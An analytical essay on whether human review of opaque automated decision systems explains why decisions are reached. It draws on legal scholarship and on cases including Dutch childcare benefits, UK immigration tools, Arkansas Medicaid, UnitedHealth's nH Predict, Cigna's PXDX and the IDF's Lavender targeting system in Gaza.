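# Does human review of an opaque AI system explain why a decision was reached?

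## What is a human reviewer meant to add, and what counts as an explanation?

In human review, a person approves, changes or rejects a computer system's recommendation before it takes effect. Welfare agencies, immigration services, insurers and armed forces all use it. For example, software might select a benefit claim for a fraud check and a caseworker decides whether to open one, or it might list a building as a possible target and an officer decides whether to approve the strike. When critics object that nobody can tell how the software reaches its results, the organisation often answers that a person looks at every one.

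The criticism concerns opaque systems, meaning systems whose users cannot tell how the inputs led to the output. Whether a reviewer answers it depends on what the reviewer is there to do, which policymakers rarely spell out. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine jobs that policymakers might have in mind. These include the obvious one, correcting errors, as well as giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, taking the blame and keeping a human being in work. A reviewer may do several of these well without helping the person affected understand why the software selected them.

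### How a scoring system flags a case

Many of these systems score cases with a model, a mathematical formula that developers build from records of past cases. Each record holds inputs, such as household size, length of the claim and changes of address, and an outcome, such as whether investigators found something wrong. A training program adjusts the formula until its results closely fit the recorded outcomes. The model then gives each new case a number, often between 0 and 1. The organisation chooses a threshold, and the system flags every person, claim or place that scores above it for action or investigation. Flagged cases then go to a reviewer.

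Usually, nobody reviews the cases that fall below a system's threshold for flagging. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes this point about social media moderators. They judge only the posts that software has already flagged, so the software has made part of the decision before they see anything.

People make choices all along this chain, and some of them are awkward. The law professor Strandburg (2019) explains in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that developers often have to train on data collected for another purpose. The recorded outcome may also be a loose stand-in for what the organisation cares about. For example, a judge deciding on bail would like to know how likely the defendant is to commit a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. A score of 0.90 can be read as a 90 per cent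 chance only if somebody has compared past scores with what turned out to be true.

### Three sources of opacity

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity because their remedies differ. Opacity is proprietary when a system's owner keeps it secret, complex when its users lack the technical training to follow it, and natural when the model is too complex for anyone to follow. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and an agency or a judge can call in experts to interpret a technical system. If even experts can't understand the model, he thinks we may need new forms of explanation, or may have to accept that some machine-made decisions have none, or keep machines away from some decisions.

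His example of secrecy is the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a risk assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The company treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how it had produced his scores. The human judge had full authority and a legal duty to give reasons. He justified a six-year prison sentence by citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, but the basis of the assessment remained secret.

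Disclosure would not always have helped. Strandburg notes that a large number of inputs makes even a simple function hard to grasp, and that nobody can write out a "deep learning" model, which passes data through many layers of calculation, as a closed equation or a decision tree. Developers still use such models because they often fit the training data better. The three kinds of opacity can also occur together. A vendor may refuse to disclose its model, the caseworker may lack the statistical training to read it, and even the vendor's own engineers may be unable to trace how it produced the result in a single case.

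### One benefits claim and three meanings of "why"

Suppose a benefits office flags every claim that scores above 0.80. One claimant moved house recently and revised his estimate of this year's income. His claim scores 0.90. The reviewer has the score and the claim file, which contains the claimant's forms, tenancy agreement, payslips and both income estimates.

She can compare the revised estimate with the payslips, check the new address against the tenancy agreement, and ring him to ask why the figure changed. If he took a job with shorter hours when he moved, the details are consistent and she clears the claim. If the payslips show earnings that he left out, she has found an irregularity and can state exactly what it is.

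She cannot tell from the file why the claim scored 0.90. The move, the revised estimate, or both together may have raised the score, or it may have been something she would never think to check, such as the hour he submitted the form. A clerk may have mistyped his date of birth. She also cannot tell from the file why the office set the threshold at 0.80 rather than, say, 0.95, in which case nobody would have opened the claim.

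A person who asks "why?" about a flagged case may want any of three explanations. The first is the reason for the output, or what in the data and the model made the system flag this case and not another. The second is the grounds for the decision, which are the evidence and rules that make it right or wrong, whatever the system did. The third is the reason for the rule, or why the organisation uses this system, data and threshold. The reviewer in the benefits office can supply the grounds. If she finds undeclared earnings, she can defend a decision to cut the payment before a tribunal, and her defence would hold even if the system had flagged the claim because of a typing error.

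Different people usually know the different answers. Strandburg divides large decision systems among agenda setters, who choose the goals, rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. The reviewer is an adjudicator. Her managers may have had a sensible reason for choosing 0.80, perhaps because they employ a limited number of investigators. She will know the reason if somebody has told her, but she could read claim files for years without discovering it.

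Whether the benefits reviewer needs the reason for the output depends on how the office wants her to use the score. Strandburg's essay contrasts two kinds of legal rule. Many American states set a blood-alcohol level above which a driver counts as intoxicated, and a judge can apply that limit without knowing the science behind it. Federal sentencing guidelines, however, suggest a sentence from which the judge may depart, and a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart without understanding the basis for the suggestion. If the reviewer treats the flag as a prompt to open the file and then judges the claim afresh, she is in much the same position as the judge applying the blood-alcohol limit. But if the office tells her to weigh the score against her own impression, she needs to know what the score is based on. She might think the house move explains the revised income and be inclined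 to discount the 0.90. If the model already accounts for the move, she would be counting the same fact twice, and she has no way of knowing whether it does.

The claimant may want the reason for the output for his own purposes, such as finding out whether the office holds false data about him. Legal decisions also arguably need reasons in a way that other useful procedures do not. Chesterman points out that regulators allow a drug onto the market if trials show that it works, even when nobody is sure how. By contrast, a higher court looks for errors in the lower court's reasons, and a failure to give any can itself be a ground of appeal.

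Official advice on human review sometimes fails to separate these meanings. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for personal data in the EU's own institutions, separates them better than most. One item calls for plain-language summaries of the system's logic, or of the reasoning in each case. Another calls for evidence that every decision is traceable to its "underlying grounds and justification". An office could satisfy the item on grounds with a good case file alone. It could satisfy the item on logic with a general summary of how the system works, which would not show the reviewer why this claim scored 0.90.

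### The case for a human reviewer

The plainest argument for review is that software makes mistakes and people catch some of them. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to detect fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate. But the difference is large when people stand to lose their wages. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

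Reviewers can also consider facts that the system has no input for. A program that calculates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate. In an example closer to the benefits office, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes how a civil servant with a background in social work might once have assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home, whereas now both sides depend on an online form. Some situations are too complicated for the form, and the document recommends letting the assessor depart from it.

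A human reviewer also gives people somebody to talk to. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost a claim to federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor knew things about herself that the database did not contain, and she needed a person to tell them to. Huq also cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggesting that people are more willing to accept a result when they feel an official has treated them fairly, although other scholars have challenged that evidence. Clyde goes further and argues that people mostly want conversation from a human decision-maker, meaning a decision that somebody can justify to them and that they can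 dispute.

Huq himself doubts that any of this establishes a general right to a human decision. His main worry is accuracy. When probation officers overrode a statistical estimate of whether an offender would reoffend, the forecasts got worse, and he cites several studies with similar findings. He adds that where the law lists the only facts that count, a reviewer with new information may have no power to act on it. These are serious points, but the evidence on overrides comes largely from forecasting, whereas the benefits reviewer is checking whether payslips match a form. If she does check, there is less reason to expect a formula to do better.

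A human reviewer may not add independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without independent judgement, whether from bias, time pressure or instructions from above. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), warns of the opposite failure, in which decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle. Organisations are poor judges of which kind of reviewer they have. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, looked at automated recruitment tools and reported in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, although the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

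### Whether reviewing a decision explains it

Suppose, though, that a careful reviewer with plenty of time catches the error, hears the claimant out and reaches the right result. Her work concerns the grounds for the decision. The arguments for review are good, but most of them would be just as good if the score had been chosen at random.

Taylor's case is a partial exception. Huq treats it as one of flawed records in an otherwise accurate database, and a person who looks up a wrong record may learn both that the result is wrong and what produced it. Review can find the reason for an output that depends on one visible fact. But the benefits score depends on many inputs, and no single page in the file accounts for it.

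A reviewer under pressure to explain a score like that will probably still give a reason. She might tell the claimant that the system flagged him because he had moved and changed his income estimate. That is plausible and may be right, but she has inferred it from the file. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output, and she cannot tell whether hers does. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer would ideally understand the basis of the recommendation and pass it on. Without that understanding, they write, the explanation is "little more than a post hoc rationalization". They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and infer that a human presence could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate. An organisation could then gain public trust from false explanations.

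A common reply is that human minds are black boxes too. Huq argues forcefully that we manage without direct access to other people's thinking, and he sees no general reason to call machines more opaque than people. Strandburg thinks the comparison misses the purpose of giving reasons. Legal systems demand reasons from officials because officials are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. A judge's opinion sets out grounds that other people can test, and nobody expects it to be an accurate record of what went on in the judge's head.

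Strandburg seems right about officials. But if judges need only give testable grounds, a benefits office might say that its reviewer gives them too, and that the origin of the score does not matter. This defence works tolerably well for the final decision on the claim, but badly for the decision to investigate, which the office took because of the flag and before anybody had looked for grounds. The claimant whose payslips turn out to be in order has still had an investigator go through his finances. The reviewer can tell him that his claim is fine, but if he asks why the office looked into his claim and not his neighbour's, she can cite only a score of 0.90 and a threshold that somebody else chose.

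## What can reviewers in welfare, immigration and insurance tell the people affected?

The benefits reviewer in the example above had a full claim file, time to read it and a claimant she could ring, but real reviewers often have less. Regulators, journalists and lawyers have documented several systems in which a person reviews the software's output, and what those reviewers could tell the people affected varied a good deal.

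### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96 per cent for poorer families. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so families sometimes have to repay a surplus. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

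The developers built the model by comparing past applications that had proved correct with others that had proved incorrect. It used several dozen risk factors. An application earned points for each factor it met, with more points for factors that carried more weight, and the total was its risk score. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant. The model also had a self-learning element, which changed the scoring over time without a programmer writing each change, so even someone who knew the original weights might not have known the current ones.

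One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, which seems unsound, because a system that gives people extra points for not being Dutch is scoring them by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

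The civil servant who received a flagged application had no information about why the score was high. Suppose two parents both forget to sign the contract with their childcare provider. The Dutch parent's score stays just low enough for automatic approval, but the other parent's foreign citizenship raises her score enough to send her application to a civil servant, who finds the missing signature. Under the policy of the time, that omission was enough for the authorities to stop her benefits and reclaim everything they had already paid. The civil servant could truthfully cite the missing signature as his grounds, but neither he nor the parent would learn that her application had been selected for review because of her citizenship.

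In practice, many parents did not even hear about the signature. As soon as the model selected an application, the authorities suspended payments and then asked the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money. Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. Amnesty reports that the authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions.

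The civil servants could not have explained the scores, because nobody had told them what the scores were based on. They could still have told a parent which document was missing, since the model did not prevent that, but the authorities withheld this information too.

They also had a financial motive to be harsh, because they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the detection methods. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking whether it was true. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021.

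Officials showed bias of their own, apart from the biased score. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched their databases for that nationality and investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it.

### Immigration recommendations in Britain

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do about migrants. Privacy International, a charity, spent a year on freedom of information requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office before the Home Office released details of how the tool works. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in Britain. The tool draws on records of people's health, vulnerabilities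 and time in detention, and on data from GPS ankle tags.

IPIC works from predefined "business rules", as Privacy International (2025) explains in announcing a later complaint about the tool. Rules that people have written down are usually easier to explain than a model trained on past cases, so the main obstacle here seems to be secrecy. The Home Office refuses to state explicitly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants would use the information to "game" the system by submitting false details. Privacy International answers that a list of the kinds of recommendation would not reveal how the tool arrives at any of them. That seems right. Gaming is a more serious concern if the rules themselves are published, but if they stay secret, a person facing deportation cannot find out whether the Home Office applied them correctly.

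Officials have to provide an explanation when they reject a recommendation from IPIC, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

As a result, the written record may explain only the decisions in which officials disagreed with the tool. If officials receive 100 recommendations to detain someone and reject five, the files will contain five explanations. For the other 95, the files need only record that somebody accepted the recommendation. A detained man's lawyer cannot tell from such a file whether the official spent an hour on the medical evidence or clicked a button. An auditor could learn a lot from the five rejections, but almost nothing about why officials agree with IPIC.

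It is reasonable to ask officials to explain why they depart from the tool's recommendations. Managers need to know when the rules produce bad recommendations, and having to give a written reason may discourage officials from overruling the tool on a hunch. Huq's evidence on probation officers suggests that such hunches can do harm. If each recommendation came with the rule behind it, an official who accepted the recommendation could be said to adopt that rule as a reason. But this would help the migrant only if somebody told him the rule, or at least that the Home Office had used the tool.

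His lawyers may not know that either. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, says in Privacy International's announcement that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. He has seen no evidence that the people concerned learn about the tool. Officials can reject a recommendation, but Privacy International suspects that targets and backlogs push them towards accepting, because accepting is less work. The documents it obtained support the claim that accepting is less work, but they do not establish how often officials accept recommendations without scrutiny.

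Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It asked the regulator to investigate and to order the Home Office to stop processing data with IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It also argued that human review is so limited in some cases that the decisions may legally count as fully automated.

The second tool helps to decide how long people on immigration bail must wear a GPS ankle tag. It calculates a "harm score", which sets a minimum period before a person can move to a handheld device that checks their fingerprints several times a day. Privacy International believes that officials only enter information for the score and check whether the minimum period is over. An official could tell a man that he has three months left on the tag, but she could explain his score only if she knew how the tool calculates it.

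### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas went further and took the decision away from nurses. Its Medicaid programme, which provides public health cover for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled and frail elderly people at home. Nurses used to assess how much care each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department began in January 2016 to allocate hours of care with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, together with a standard assessment.

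Seven people who received care sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had reduced hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the state supreme court's ruling that year. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours.

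In May 2018 the trial court barred the department from using RUGs for anybody until it had properly adopted the rule. The department had to give public notice of the new rule, but its notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change in method. The litigation therefore depended on how the state had introduced the rule, rather than on what a nurse could tell a patient about a particular cut.

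The state could not return to the nurses' judgement either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal official told the state's Medicaid director that the federal agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", and that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours".

The federal position is understandable, because two nurses can assess the same patient and set different hours, and patients can fairly complain if their hours depend on which nurse visits. But a nurse who sets the hours herself can also explain them. She can tell a man that he needs help with washing in the morning and with getting to bed, and that she has allowed two hours for each. If a formula sets the hours, she can confirm the facts that went into it, but she can't explain why the result is 23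 hours rather than 40 unless somebody has taught her the formula. She also can't add hours if she thinks 23 will leave him in bed all afternoon, so strictly speaking this isn't human review.

Arkansas later moved to another system, and the disputes continued. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) describes three elderly, disabled clients who had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The state ended one client's care and made large cuts to the others'. Legal Aid, which represented them, reports that they won their appeal against state officials in December 2022.

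### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth says that doctors make every decision to refuse care on medical grounds, without relying on its software. If so, its patients are in a much better position than the Dutch parents.

The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health cover that older Americans are entitled to. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, where they receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. Its software, nH Predict, uses data on past patients to estimate how long a new patient will stay there, how much they will recover and how much help they will need at home.

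UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the reviewers' roles. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, can see the estimates and uses them to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the dates on which she will review whether he still needs to be in the facility. On each date she collects documents from the facility and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. She cannot refuse care herself. The medical director examines the clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria, such as whether the patient needs daily skilled care that he can practically receive only in a facility. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

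On this account, the medical director can give good grounds for ending a stay. She might tell a patient that he now needs a therapist only twice a week and can see one from home. But the software still affects the timing. If its estimate leads the coordinator to schedule a review on day 14 instead of day 20, the patient could lose his cover six days earlier. The director's grounds for ending the stay would not explain why the review took place on day 14.

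There is also evidence that coordinators had less freedom than the company suggests. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days that the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, it would leave almost no room for a coordinator's judgement. If they applied it to the average across patients, she could let one stay run over if others ran short, but she would still have a reason to watch the estimate. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care.

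Patients and their families have sued, alleging that nH Predict made decisions that the insurance documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make. In February 2025 the judge dismissed all the claims except those based on this alleged broken promise, because federal Medicare law overrides the others. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the promised review. A court can settle that question without finding out why the software gave any particular patient 14 days.

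The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators, which could reveal whether the 1 per cent goal existed and what happened to staff who missed it. But UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the software. The plaintiffs could therefore get a good general description of nH Predict and still be unable to work out why it produced one patient's estimate.

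The court also noted a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's rate of refusals for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the software in 2019. But naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as the software, so we can't tell from the figure which of these caused the increase.

The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anybody's cover. In May 2026 the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). That timetable may slip, because in September she let UnitedHealth add a new defence, extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (US District Court for the District of Minnesota,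 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

### Cigna's PXDX

The insurer Cigna uses a much simpler system to check bills for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Its staff listed the diagnoses for which each test counts as medically necessary. When a doctor sends in a bill, software compares the diagnosis code with the list. If the code is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors for denial. Cigna calls the system PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

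ProPublica, an American news organisation, investigated the system with The Capitol Forum and obtained internal records of how long the medical directors took. Over two months in 2022, the directors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

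Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a public reply, Cigna (2023) described PXDX as code-matching software and said it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, that patients have already been treated by then, and that most of them owe nothing extra after a denial.

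These replies do not contradict the timings. If Cigna pays 94 per cent of claims and denies the rest, 300,000 denials would come from about five million claims, which is plausible for a large insurer. Whether a list of codes is called an "algorithm" also makes little difference to a patient whose file nobody opened.

One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose bones ached. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay and wrote that the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

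He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previous vitamin D deficiency. The reason was poor, since people usually need a test to find out that they have a deficiency, but it was specific enough for him to see what was wrong with it, unlike the phrase in the first letter. He took the case to an outside doctor, who read his medical record and found, seven months after the test, that the test was justified. Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PXDX denial.

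The reporters also found out why Cigna put one procedure on the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Cigna officials calculated that adding the test to PXDX would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in a presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and help keep premiums down. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it was meant to stop payments for unnecessary or harmful care. These may all be honest reasons for the rule, but a medical director could sign denials in batches without knowing any of them.

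Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the California judge let part of the case continue in March 2025 but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately supported their claims for denied benefits. He gave them a chance to try again. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted Cigna's argument that three named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. A patient may struggle even to establish which process produced a denial letter.

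Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Later that month, the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider group of patients, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to reply (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

### Facts about the file and reasons for the flag

When reviewers in these systems had something to pass on, it was usually a fact from the file. A Dutch official could have named a missing signature, and UnitedHealth's doctors can tell a patient that he no longer needs daily care. Such facts are useful, and Van Terheyden won because the second Cigna doctor gave him a specific reason he could challenge. But facts from the file would not have explained to a Dutch mother why the authorities opened hers, or to a man on bail why the Home Office's tool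 gave him a high harm score.

PXDX comes closest to a counter-example. It flags a claim because the diagnosis code is not on the list, which anyone can understand. That probably explains van Terheyden's first denial too, although Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test. Cigna says its letter to the treating doctor explains that he can resubmit the claim with an updated code, and that its medical directors are available to discuss the decision. A doctor who reads that letter learns roughly what went wrong and how to fix it, which is more than the Dutch authorities told most parents.

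The explanation is possible because people wrote the list and the software only checks claims against it. The human review adds very little, because Cigna could print the mismatched code on every letter without having a doctor sign it, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has no time to find out anything else.

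## What did human review of AI-generated targets in Gaza show about why they were selected?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used software to help find targets in Gaza since the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. One system, Lavender, covers people, and another, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), covers buildings and other physical objects. The IDF says that a trained analyst independently examines every suggestion. Officers who used Lavender say that early in the war they often checked only that the person was a man, and one said this took about 20 seconds.

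The officers' account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generates targets.

### How Lavender produces a list

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics those members shared, then searched for them in everyone else. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. After a human check, an officer could enter the person's name into tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?",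 which sent an alert when the person came home. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

Some of this has better support than anonymous testimony. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the decisions. The military had already used the system in Gaza in May 2021. Human Rights Watch analysed the presentation and believes it describes either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. This inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the military has confirmed it.

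It is also uncertain whether Lavender uses the best-known examples of features said to raise a person's rating. They come from a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, which explains how to build a "target machine" but doesn't mention Lavender. He suggests looking for people who share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, change phones every few months or often change address. He writes that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds more. If Lavender uses such features, war would make them less informative, because many civilians in Gaza have had to move house and replace their phones.

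Whether an officer could learn why Lavender had picked a man depends largely on whether people or software chose the criteria. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks that someone at Unit 8200 specifies that a Hamas member has attributes X, Y and Z, and the software finds the people who match. If so, an officer could look up the three attributes, much as Cigna could print the mismatched code on a denial letter. But the lecture describes software that itself identifies what known militants have in common. Sariel's book mentions "hundreds and thousands" of possible features, and an officer who sees only the final rating could not tell which ones mattered.

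### Learning without confirmed civilians

The method in the lecture is positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have confirmed examples of only one kind. The developers of the Dutch benefits model, by contrast, had examples of both correct and incorrect applications. For a system like Lavender, the confirmed examples are people whom the military already believes to be militants, and everyone else in the data is unlabelled. Human Rights Watch loosely calls the unlabelled people "negative". Most of them are civilians, but some are militants whom Israel has not identified.

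This makes the ratings hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people share the same features, 40 of them are militants, and Israeli intelligence already knows about 20 of those militants. The training data then contains 20 labelled people and 80 unlabelled ones, so people with these features appear to have a 20 per cent chance of being militants, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The developers could double the result if they knew that intelligence had identified half of all militants and that this half was typical of the rest, but they are unlikely to know either of these things about a secret organisation. If Israel has mostly identified militants who are careless with their phones, the model may learn to recognise careless phone users.

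The published description also mentions no training data on people whom analysts had investigated and rejected as targets. Those records would contain the difficult cases, such as a militant's brother who calls him every day or a man who bought an operative's old phone. Without them, the model would have little data for distinguishing militants from people who live among them.

The training labels may have been unreliable too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained with these workers labelled as operatives would tend to give high ratings to people with similar phone use. An officer can't tell from a rating of 90 whether a man resembles a member of a rocket crew or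 a civil defence worker.

### How the Gospel suggests buildings

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a page updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might investigate. According to the NZ Herald, an analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but has less information about it than about Lavender.

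A reviewer may find a building easier to check than a person. A former military leader told the NZ Herald that the software's image recognition could detect tiny changes in years of satellite pictures that might suggest Hamas had dug a tunnel under farmland. If the system shows the reviewer which patch of ground changed, she can herself compare the pictures from before and after. She would then know roughly what prompted the suggestion and have some evidence for or against the target.

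Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says that the Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants. An analyst would learn nothing useful from a picture of such a house, which is listed because of someone who lives there. To find out why the system picked it, she would have to ask how the military identified that person as a suspected militant.

### What the officers say they checked

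Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, an officer who wanted to add a person to the target list had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. The military could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of the armed wing as a target, however junior, and it could not do the same work for tens of thousands of people.

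The sources say that about two weeks into the war, the military gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. After that, officers did not have to find out why the system had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, they only had to check that the target was male. The military assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed wings have no women.

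A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and reviewed dozens a day. He explained that it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers had made fuller checks at first, but stopped when they found that Lavender was usually right. Automation bias may have contributed to that, but on this account the officers approved targets without real scrutiny because the protocol allowed it.

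Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, although more than one source described the check on sex. The sources disagree about timing. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, because the military wanted to save bombs. But the general approval supposedly began then, and another source remembered officers adding everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems a few weeks later, so it is unclear how many people went through the quick check.

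B. defended the system, saying that he trusted statistics far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Huq's evidence on probation officers gives his argument some support. But the argument is a reason to do without the reviewer's judgement, and it gives no reason to think that the reviewer understands the list.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) points out that, in B.'s own account, permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage, the expected harm to other people and buildings. This could save a family by stopping the strike, but officers were examining who else was in the house, on the assumption that the man himself belonged to Hamas.

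### A worked example of the check on sex

Suppose that Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and that ten of those 100 are women. The 900 people listed correctly are all men, as the officers assumed members of the armed wings to be. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name finishes in about five and a half hours. He removes the ten women, leaving 990 names, 90 of which are wrong.

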